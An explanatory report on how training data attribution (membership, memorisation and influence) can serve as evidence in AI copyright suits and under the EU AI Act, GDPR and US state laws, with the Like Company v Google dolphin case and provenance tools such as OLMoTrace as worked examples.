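# Training data attribution as legal and regulatory evidence about AI models

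## What attribution evidence has to prove

Training data attribution methods link what an AI model does to its training data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern field to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. Most uses since then have been technical, such as picking better training data or finding where a model got a fact.

More than one hundred pending lawsuits assert that generative AI infringes copyright, by the count in Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), and most of them challenge the training itself. An author in such a suit would like an expert to show that the model was trained on her book, or that a particular answer came from the book. Regulators and auditors want similar evidence. How much attribution methods can help any of them depends on what they have to prove, because people use "attribution"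 for at least three different claims.

### How a model comes out of its data

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them, called the architecture. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a trained model given "The dog barked at the" may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon".

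Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. The developer's software runs a small random batch of text through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. The usual loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If $p$ was 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.7; if $p$ was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The software then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

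Pretraining runs this loop over an enormous, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective data set, such as example dialogues that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. A disputed work can enter at either stage, and litigants argue over the distinction. In one US case against Google, the plaintiffs also asked for the data used in the later stages. They say Google refused on the ground that the case concerned only pretraining.

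The training process does not record sources. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives three reasons. First, the batches are random, so the final weights depend on the path that training happened to take, which is hard to reverse. Second, each of the billions of weights combines small adjustments from a great many texts. Third, the architecture has no component that assigns credit to sources. A developer can log which text went into which batch, but that log is separate from the model and exists only if someone chose to keep it.

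One can point to the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary computer file. Lemley and Cooper note that even a model's builders typically can't say what it has retained or where, and that the companies aren't hiding the answer. Brando is more hopeful and blames design choices and limited investment for this lack of knowledge.

### Three claims about one article

Membership means that a given work or record was in the data a model was trained on. Whether the developer included it is a yes-or-no question about the past.

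Memorisation means that a model's finished weights allow close reproduction of a training text or image. For text, the model gives each next token of the original a much higher probability than the alternatives, so its output follows the original. Extraction means prompting the model until it outputs that text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says the field usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, for a valid extraction, since a shorter match may be a coincidence.

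Influence is how much a model's behaviour would differ had the developer left certain training data out. If $f$ measures the behaviour (say, the probability of a particular answer), $D$ is the training set and $z$ the item in question, then the influence of $z$ is

$$f(\text{model trained on } D) - f(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } z).$$

A positive number means that $z$ pushed towards the behaviour, and a negative number means that it pushed against it. The number is meaningful only once someone has specified both the behaviour and the data. Deng and colleagues list options for the data that range from single tokens to whole domains of text.

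A dispute over a Hungarian news story shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. In July 2023 a website belonging to Like Company reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the site's article on the plan, which it did. Like Company sued, alleging among other things that Google had trained on its articles. Gemini could have produced the summary in more than one way.

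Google may have trained on the article without it having much effect on the model. Lemley and Cooper report two experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. The output did include character names that weren't in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the book, either from the novel itself or from other people's writing about it. Membership can therefore occur without demonstrable memorisation. It could also occur without influence. If ten other outlets covered the dolphins, removing one article might leave the model's answer unchanged.

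Or perhaps Google never took the article from Like Company's site, but other sites had copied passages from it. The model might then reproduce sentences from a page that was never in its data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a similar case in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that a model completed word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained new models. These still completed about 40% of the sequences, in many cases because near-duplicates or shorter fragments remained in the data, and in others because the text was predictable, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that overlapped only in part, the figure fell to about 1%.

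So whether those texts were "in" the data depends on how much overlap counts as the same text, and a court would have to decide that before any test could answer the question. The experiment also shows that memorisation and influence are different. The model could still complete 40% of the texts after their exact copies were removed, so for those texts the copies made no difference to whether it could complete them.

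A third possibility is that a rival outlet rewrote the story and Google trained only on the rewrite. Like Company's reporting would then shape what the chatbot tells people about dolphins, even though the original article was not in the training data and the model could not have memorized it. Strictly speaking, the influence belongs to the rewrite, because the original cannot be removed from a data set that never contained it. To claim that influence for the original, the publisher would need evidence of where the rewrite came from, which no test on the model supplies.

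Gemini can search the web while it composes an answer and feed what it finds into the model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. This is the explanation the case best supports, and it involves none of the three claims. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* points out that such an answer may have no connection to the training data. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, wrote in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on the articles, but that Gemini presumably did use them to answer users. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

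The dolphin summary is poor evidence even of retrieval. The user's question already mentioned the website, the singer and the plan. The answer added a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. Rijo reports that none of these details were in the article, and the figures are inconsistent, since a pool that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that no one can completely rule out a statistical system reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles.

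### Who needs which claim

A copyright claimant who objects to copying during training must prove membership, meaning that the work was in the training data, while one who argues that the model is itself an unlawful copy must prove memorisation. Courts have split on the second theory. Lemley and Cooper describe a German decision that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, and an English one that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. They expect US courts to find a copy in the model only where extracting the work is straightforward. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of the American suits.) *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) goes further, warning against treating memorisation attacks as evidence of a copy in the model and proposing to assess the outputs instead. On that view, a claimant needs an infringing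 output, and what an expert could prompt the model to produce matters much less.

A work's influence on a model seldom determines whether somebody infringed. It matters when people divide money, for example under the schemes Brando suggests, in which payment depends on each work's estimated contribution.

A person harmed by a model's output may not need attribution evidence. If a chatbot falsely describes a man as a convicted fraudster, the answer itself proves the false statement. But if he argues that the developer should have left a notorious gossip site out of the training data, he has to prove influence, meaning that the answer would have been different without the site. Showing that the site was in the data is not enough.

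Developers defending a claim mostly want to prove that a work was not in the training data. Good records can show this, but a failed attempt to extract the work cannot. Lemley and Cooper stress that a model may have memorised text that a given procedure doesn't bring out, and *Sandman Slim* was in the data all along. A developer may also concede that the work was in the data but argue that it made no difference to the output, in which case the dispute is about influence.

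A regulator checking documents under a statute such as the EU's AI Act needs to establish membership and origin, and can often do both from paperwork if it is accurate. An auditor who wants to know why a hiring model marks down women's applications has little use for either. She needs to measure the influence of whole groups of data, such as all of one employer's past decisions, because no single record is likely to matter much.

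### What each party can see

| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Prompting, attempts at extraction, some membership tests | Any user, including most claimants |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how strongly the model expected each token of a work | Users of some commercial interfaces; anyone who holds the weights |
| Weights | Computing gradients; running any prompt without the product's filters | The developer; everybody, if the weights are public |
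| Training data | Searching for the work directly | The developer; the other side's experts, if a court orders disclosure |
| Whole training run (data, code, settings, intermediate versions) | Retraining without the data and measuring the difference | The developer, if it kept everything and can pay |

A developer may publish weights and keep the data secret, so these levels don't always build on one another. Even the lowest level allows some testing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the opening of a text, samples many continuations and scores how closely they match the real one. But a commercial chatbot's filters may block text that the underlying model has memorised, so finding no sign of memorisation in a chatbot is weaker evidence than the same result from running the weights directly.

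Proving influence requires the most access. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what outsiders can do when the developer withholds the model. The music service Suno, for example, lets users query its model but discloses nothing about the architecture. One workaround is to train a stand-in model on the same data and compute influence scores on it. This worked when the stand-in came from the same family of architectures as the target, and failed when the researchers chose a stand-in without knowing the target's family. Every setting in the paper also assumes that the outsider has the training data, because influence scores can't be computed without candidate data. A publisher facing a closed chatbot usually doesn't have that data. Membership tests are the natural fallback, but as Brando notes, they cannot measure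 the degree of influence.

### Burden of proof, admissibility and weight

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. It normally rests on the party who makes the allegation. The amount of proof required varies. In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, the claimant has to show that the allegation is more likely true than not, while a German judge has to be convinced of it. The burden is hardest to meet when the other side holds the records. Like Company could not see Google's training data, but Google did not have to prove that it hadn't used the articles at issue. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Advocate General called the training questions hypothetical partly because there was no evidence that Google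 had used the articles.

Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all. American judges screen an expert's method before a jury hears it, under tests with their own case law; judges in much of continental Europe exclude little. (When Szpunar calls the training questions "inadmissible", he means that the Court should decline to answer them, which is a separate matter from evidence.)

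Weight is how much a piece of evidence counts once it is admitted. The technical details start to matter here, and Cooper gives a current example. Prospective plaintiffs had asked him about citing the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts matches as short as five consecutive words, pooled over a hundred attempts at every excerpt, with prompts that summarise the passage the model is supposed to recall. Cooper considers the measurement invalid, but he accepts that the paper also contains genuine unbroken reproductions, some hundreds of words long. An expert could present both results to a judge as proof of memorisation, but only the long passages would deserve much weight.

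Opponents will also try to weaken a claimant's evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a dispute in which the judge cannot inspect the training corpus and the accused developer has an incentive to disguise it, for instance by paraphrasing the texts before training. It concludes that existing membership tests respond mainly to wording and to differences between collections of text, which makes them fragile evidence once the developer has paraphrased the texts.

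## What regulators require to be traceable

A claimant who cannot see the training data may still benefit if a statute requires the developer to describe it or allows an official to inspect it. The European Union and several American states have passed such statutes. Most of the records they require describe whole datasets, so they give only rough evidence of membership (whether a particular document was in the training data) and don't help with other questions. Under data protection law, it also matters whether a model has memorised its training data. None of the laws below requires anyone to calculate how much a particular document influenced a particular output, although at least one attribution tool includes a ready-made compliance report for the EU's AI Act.

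### The AI Act's timetable after July 2026

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system in their own work. A company that sells software for screening job applications is a provider, and the employer that runs the software is a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

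In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Legislators explained in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, that the late arrival of technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, gives the new dates in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

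| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and public data summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Commission's powers to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Data governance, documentation and logs for hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
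| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

So an applicant whom a hiring system rejects in December 2026 can't yet count on any of the records required for high-risk systems. For some systems these records may never exist, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

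### The file behind a high-risk system

Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data under practices that cover the data's origin and preparation, including labelling, cleaning and combining. For personal data, these practices must also cover the original purpose of collection. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

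Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Annex IV to the Act lists what it must contain. Where relevant, it must include datasheets that describe the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation is for regulators and certifiers, and these articles don't give rejected applicants or copyright owners a right to read it.

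An auditor might want to know why a hiring model marks down women's applications. She might learn from a good file that the vendor trained on past decisions from three employers, that one of them hired few women, and that the vendor dropped incomplete applications. This establishes membership for a group of records, but not whether the model would score women differently if the vendor had left that employer out. The vendor can examine its data for bias by counting and comparing groups, and Article 10 doesn't require it to retrain the model without the suspect data. If the auditor could run that experiment, she would know from the file which data to remove.

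The file may be much less useful for tracing a single record or book. Annex IV requires a "general description" of the datasets, which a provider can give without listing their contents.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation and several other documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it does not list the training data. Article 17 requires procedures for data retention without setting a period. A regulator who asks for the data in the sixth year may therefore find that it no longer exists and that only a thorough description remains, which can't be searched for a missing work or used to retrain a model.

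### Event logs, and a tool that promises compliance

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor how it operates. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

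Providers must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Authorities can request access to a provider's logs. The logs are evidence of what a system did on a given day, not of membership, memorisation or influence. A log could sometimes settle a dispute about retrieval. If Google had recorded which web pages Gemini fetched before it summarised the dolphin story, Like Company's lawyers would have had stronger evidence than an inference from the output. But a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 12 does not specifically require even high-risk systems to log the pages they fetch.

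*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a tool that saves compressed gradients while a model trains, along with the source file of each training row. Users can later estimate from the gradients which rows influenced an output. According to the paper, the records can also be used to answer audit queries under Article 26, and the tool can export a compliance report labelled with the article's number. The sample report contains a model fingerprint, the name of a source file (credit_scores.csv), row numbers, preprocessing steps, summary attribution scores before and after a correction, and a record of erased rows.

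Article 26 requires none of that. It requires logs of the system's operation, and the sample report doesn't record when a bank used the model, on which applicant, or with what result. A bank that kept only these reports would therefore break the logging rule, which it could meet without computing any attribution scores. Article 26 also applies to deployers, and a bank that buys a credit model usually has neither the training data nor the gradients needed to compute those scores.

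The claim is easier to defend as a claim about other articles. Article 10 and Annex IV require providers to supply the kind of information that source files and preprocessing steps contain. A deployer can become a provider under Article 25 if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the result is still high-risk. A bank that fine-tunes a purchased credit model heavily enough might therefore become a provider. A tool that tracks its training rows would then save it work, although these provisions still wouldn't require the attribution scores.

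The report's erasure record lists the erased rows and adds a certificate hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can show that nobody has edited the record since, but not that the model has lost what it learned from those rows. Nautival says that the tool's unlearning method is approximate and carries no formal guarantee, and advises anyone with strict erasure obligations to add a certified method.

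### The public summary for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to produce four things. The first is a technical file, which they must give on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The file covers the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them. The second is a shorter file for companies that build products on the model. The third is a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The fourth is a published, "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two files unless the model poses systemic risk, but not from the copyright policy or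 the summary.

Only the last of these has to be public, so it matters most to authors. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for it, as a "common minimal baseline". According to the Act's preamble, cited in slides by the AI Office (2025), the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights, but it should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets.

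The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells rightsholders that developers will list the large public datasets they used and describe other datasets. For material scraped from the web, developers will name their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), give the period of collection and describe the content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the template also has developers disclose unlicensed private datasets, user interactions and synthetic data. The news site PYMNTS reports that developers must also list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of data collected, or the top 5% if they are small or medium-sized companies. The Commission's notice only makes a recommendation for domains below those cutoffs.

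If a developer scraped two million domains, it would list 200,000 of them, and a small Hungarian entertainment site might rank too low to appear. Its absence therefore wouldn't prove that the developer hadn't scraped it. If the site did appear, its publisher would know that the developer had collected pages from it during the stated period, but not whether those pages included the dolphin article or whether filters had removed the article before training. The summary is evidence of whether a particular work was in the training data, but not proof.

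For an author, the name of a public dataset of books may be more useful than the whole list of domains. If she can obtain a copy, she can search it for her book. If the book is there, the developer would have to argue that it was removed before training.

### What officials can demand to see

Article 74 gives the authorities that police high-risk systems stronger tools than any outsider has. These national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, have full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already tried audits based on the data and documents and found them insufficient. An official with the data can search it for a disputed record, which gives far better evidence of whether the record was used in training than a statistical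 test on the finished model.

Some high-risk systems also need certification from an independent organisation called a notified body. It gets the datasets too, and can examine the trained model and its weights if other reasonable checks prove insufficient. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Most providers of hiring or credit systems won't need this certification, because the Act lets them assess their own systems.

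Under Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle whether discrimination occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. Of everything in the Act, this testing is probably the most likely to involve influence measurements, since an authority with the training data could try to find out what made a hiring model treat women differently. However, the Act refers to testing "the high-risk AI system" and doesn't specify whether that includes a model retrained without one employer's records. A provider could object that the retrained model is a different system.

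The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can request the provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts if necessary, and the Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

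Unlike Article 74, Article 92 has no clause on training datasets. The Commission could try to obtain them as "additional information" under Article 91, but a provider might argue that its data summary can be checked without the full datasets. If the provider won, the AI Office would have to test the model from outside. It could attempt extraction or membership inference with better access than a publisher has, but it would be just as uncertain about what a negative result means.

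The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of supervising AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the new provisions, the Office can order such a company to explain its system and to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for its assessment. It can also use Article 74's power over datasets, but only if the system is high-risk. The retention order could matter because a later request can't recover training data that a company has deleted in the ordinary course of business, and the ten-year rule for documents doesn't protect that data.

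An author shouldn't expect access to the information officials collect. Officials must protect trade secrets, may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The AI Office may use what it gathers under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. It must publish its decisions against companies under those powers, including names and the main content, so a claimant might learn that a developer's records were false without seeing them. She would need disclosure in a lawsuit to get the records, and that follows separate rules.

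### Personal data inside a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights that the AI Act does not. Under Article 15, a person can ask a company whether it is processing data about her. If the company got the data from somebody else, she can also ask for any available information about the source. Under Article 17, she can demand that the company erase the data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

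If a developer has trained a model on posts in which a woman discussed her illness, it can find the posts in its stored dataset and delete them, but this doesn't change the model's weights. Whether she can demand more depends partly on whether the model itself still contains personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. It said that authorities must decide this case by case, and rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally.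 Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

In the previous section's terms, this is a test for memorisation, and the Board expects technical evidence. Authorities are to examine how the developer selected and cleaned its data, which privacy techniques it used in training, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference, extraction of training text and data reconstruction. A single successful extraction of someone's medical history would badly damage a claim of anonymity, and failed attacks would support the claim only to the extent that they resembled what a capable outsider would try.

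The developer also carries more of the burden than Google did against Like Company, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance. If a developer's documents don't convince the authority that its model is anonymous, the authority can find that the developer breached that duty. The Opinion guides the authorities and is not legislation, so a court could disagree with it.

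If a developer trained unlawfully on personal data, the Board envisages remedies ranging from fines to deleting the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that deletion is impossible, an authority might order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. A developer might argue that deleting the model is disproportionate because the unlawful data had almost no influence on it, but the Opinion does not require either side to measure that influence.

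### Disclosure, audits and deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the AI Act. The closest US equivalent to the European data summary is required by California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (which may be a range), when the data was collected and how it was cleaned. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information, synthetic data or copyrighted works.

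Anyone can read these summaries, but they are weak evidence that a particular work was in the training data. Almost any large collection of web text contains copyrighted works, so if a developer answers "yes" when asked whether its data includes any, a novelist still doesn't know whether her novel is among them. The entry for sources is more useful if it names a collection she can search.

The state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, concern safety and contribute little to any of the three claims. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes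 Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may well come across problems with training data, but the audits examine how a company manages dangerous capabilities, so a publisher can't rely on them to find out whether its articles were used.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has imposed the harshest consequence, which is making companies delete their models. The evidence linking a model to the disputed data is also the simplest, since it only has to show that the company used the data to develop the model. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. It alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the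 photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with them, in whole or in part. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data in a weight-loss app, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over its use of facial recognition.

The words "in part" make the order depend on membership, so the company must delete any model it developed using the photos, even if they didn't improve the model at all. That may be reasonable for a face recognition system built largely from one app's users, but it is harder to defend for a language model when the unlawful data is a tiny fraction of the training data. The FTC's orders in these cases came from settlements and bind only the companies concerned, so they don't show how a judge would treat a developer who offered evidence that the data had negligible influence.

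### Reasons for a decision

Rules that entitle people to an explanation come closest to influence, and the two are easy to confuse. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. One method the official commentary suggests for lenders that use scoring systems is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short, such as the length of her credit history.

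That explanation concerns the applicant's characteristics, and training data attribution concerns other people's records. Let $s_D(x)$ be the score that a model trained on data $D$ gives to applicant $x$. An explanation of her refusal typically relies on a comparison such as

$$s_D(x') - s_D(x),$$

where $x'$ is the same applicant with a longer credit history. The influence of a group of old loans $z$ is

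$$s_D(x) - s_{D \setminus z}(x),$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the training data without those loans. The first comparison needs only the finished model. The second needs a retrained one, or an estimate of what it would do. A lender can therefore comply with Regulation B without knowing why its model penalises short histories in the first place.

Similarly, under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear whom it binds before then. The deployer typically has no training data to consult, and the article does not require it to get any.

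Article 13 contains the closest reference to an attribution feature. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe, "where applicable", its technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider that built attribution into its product would presumably have to describe it there, but the article does not require providers to build it.

In a 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, Brando recommended that the law go further, with technical standards that specify how developers report attribution for a model. The briefing also classed influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of removing data without retraining, as proofs of concept that were not mature enough for large models. A legislator who adopted the recommendation would have to specify which influence to measure as well as which method to use. For example, the influence of one old loan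 on one applicant's score is a different quantity from the influence of all of a lender's loans on women's approval rates. If a rule required only "the attribution score", the developer could report whichever one looked better.

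## Records of where training data came from

A developer can satisfy most of these laws with a general description of a dataset. Proving that the developer trained a model on a particular article requires a more detailed record, because software alters, merges and discards documents between the web page and the training batch. If the record has a gap at any step, the other side can argue that the article was discarded there.

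### From web page to training batch

Suppose that a crawler did collect Like Company's story about the dolphins. The article would then go through roughly these steps.

| Step | What happens to the article | What a record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A program downloads the page | The address, the time, the raw file, and any opt-out the site displayed that day |
| Text extraction | Another program strips out menus, adverts and code | The program's version, and a link from the raw file to the extracted text |
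| Filtering | Rules and classifiers discard spam, unwanted languages and text of low quality | The rules and thresholds, and which documents they removed |
| Deduplication | Software groups identical and nearly identical texts and keeps one from each group | Which copies it grouped, and which one it kept |
| Mixing | The developer decides how much of each dataset to use | The share of each dataset, and the number of passes through it |
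| Sampling order | Software shuffles the documents, cuts them into pieces and puts the pieces into batches | The random seed, the code, and which piece went into which batch |

Deduplication can mislead anyone who searches by web address. To find near-duplicates, the software typically cuts each text into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the sets of runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

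Two versions of the dolphin story with 400 runs each, 370 of them in common, would score 370/430, or 0.86. If the developer's threshold is 0.8, the software keeps only one version, which may well be the copy on somebody else's site. In that case, the final dataset would contain nearly all of Like Company's article but nothing from its domain. A loose rewrite that shares only 150 runs would score 0.23, so the software would keep both texts.

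When developers mix datasets, they may use only part of some of them, so a record that a page was in a dataset may not prove that the model trained on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3 lists five training datasets and the number of passes training made through each. Training made 3.4 passes through the Wikipedia text but only 0.44 of a pass through the filtered web crawl. If the software drew pages at random, a given page in that crawl had a 44% chance of being used. A publisher with one page in the crawl could not show on that evidence alone that training more likely than not used it, though a publisher with a thousand pages could be practically certain that training used some of them. A copyright claimant may not need to prove that training used her work, since she can also object to the copy the developer made when it assembled the dataset.

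The sampling order matters less for determining whether the article was in the training data. An expert needs the order to repeat the training run, or to work out whether an intermediate version of the model had already been trained on the article.

### Hashes, manifests, data cards and lineage tools

A content hash, the kind of code that Traceprop attaches to its erasure record, can also show that a publisher's file is in a developer's dataset. If two files have the same hash, they are for practical purposes identical. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use the publisher's file, because extracting the text is enough to change the hash. A hash also doesn't show when it was made, so it is most useful as evidence if the developer deposited it with an outsider before the dispute began.

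A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset, usually with the source, size and hash of each. A hash of the whole list makes later changes to any entry detectable. A manifest that lists individual documents is good evidence of what a dataset contained. A developer can also use it to show that a work was absent, provided an expert also checks for other copies of the text. A manifest is much less useful if it lists only large archive files that each hold thousands of pages.

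A data card is a written description of a dataset, much like the datasheets in the AI Act's technical file. As evidence, a card proves only what its writer said about the data, so a court would want other evidence that the description is accurate.

Lineage tools automatically log the inputs, code version, settings and outputs each time a program in the pipeline runs, so an auditor can later trace a batch back to a web page. The log covers only the work that engineers do through the tool. If someone copies a folder of books onto the training cluster by hand, there may be no entry for it. A developer could also keep all these records in order and still train on other data, and only a proof tied to the training run itself could rule that out.

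A company's manifest can also list the wrong licence for a dataset because the company copied an incorrect label from the site where it downloaded the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (October 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets, from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections, back to their sources and licences, with guidance from legal and AI experts. On the popular sites that host such datasets, more than 70% had no licence label and error rates exceeded 50%. Even after going back to the original sources, the auditors could not identify a licence for about 30% of the datasets.

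The auditors also released a tool that generates a "Data Provenance Card" for the datasets a developer selects. This removes one source of copying errors, though any errors in the underlying labels will also appear in the card. The percentages apply to curated fine-tuning data as it stood three years ago. They don't apply to web crawls, where every site has its own terms and most pages have no machine-readable licence.

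### Searching the data directly

Searching the training data itself requires an index, because reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) were able to build *OLMoTrace*, a tool that compares a model's answer with all of that data, some 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes around four and a half seconds to process an answer of about 450 tokens.

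The index is a suffix array. Take a corpus that consists of the six words "the dog barked at the cat". A stretch of text runs from each word to the end, and sorting these six stretches alphabetically gives:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 4 | at the cat |
| 3 | barked at the cat |
| 6 | cat |
| 2 | dog barked at the cat |
| 5 | the cat |
| 1 | the dog barked at the cat |

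The suffix array is the left-hand column. All occurrences of any phrase are next to each other in the sorted list (both occurrences of "the" are at the bottom), so software can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory. For 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 halvings. The same lookup gives the longest match. If a model writes "the dog slept", that text would sort directly after the last row, and comparing it with that row shows that the corpus contains "the dog" but not "the dog slept".

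*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the rest of the procedure. OLMoTrace splits the answer into tokens and finds the longest match in the training data starting at each token that begins a new word. It then adjusts the matches so they don't break words, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In the review's example, a model's short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The user can then open the documents that contain them.

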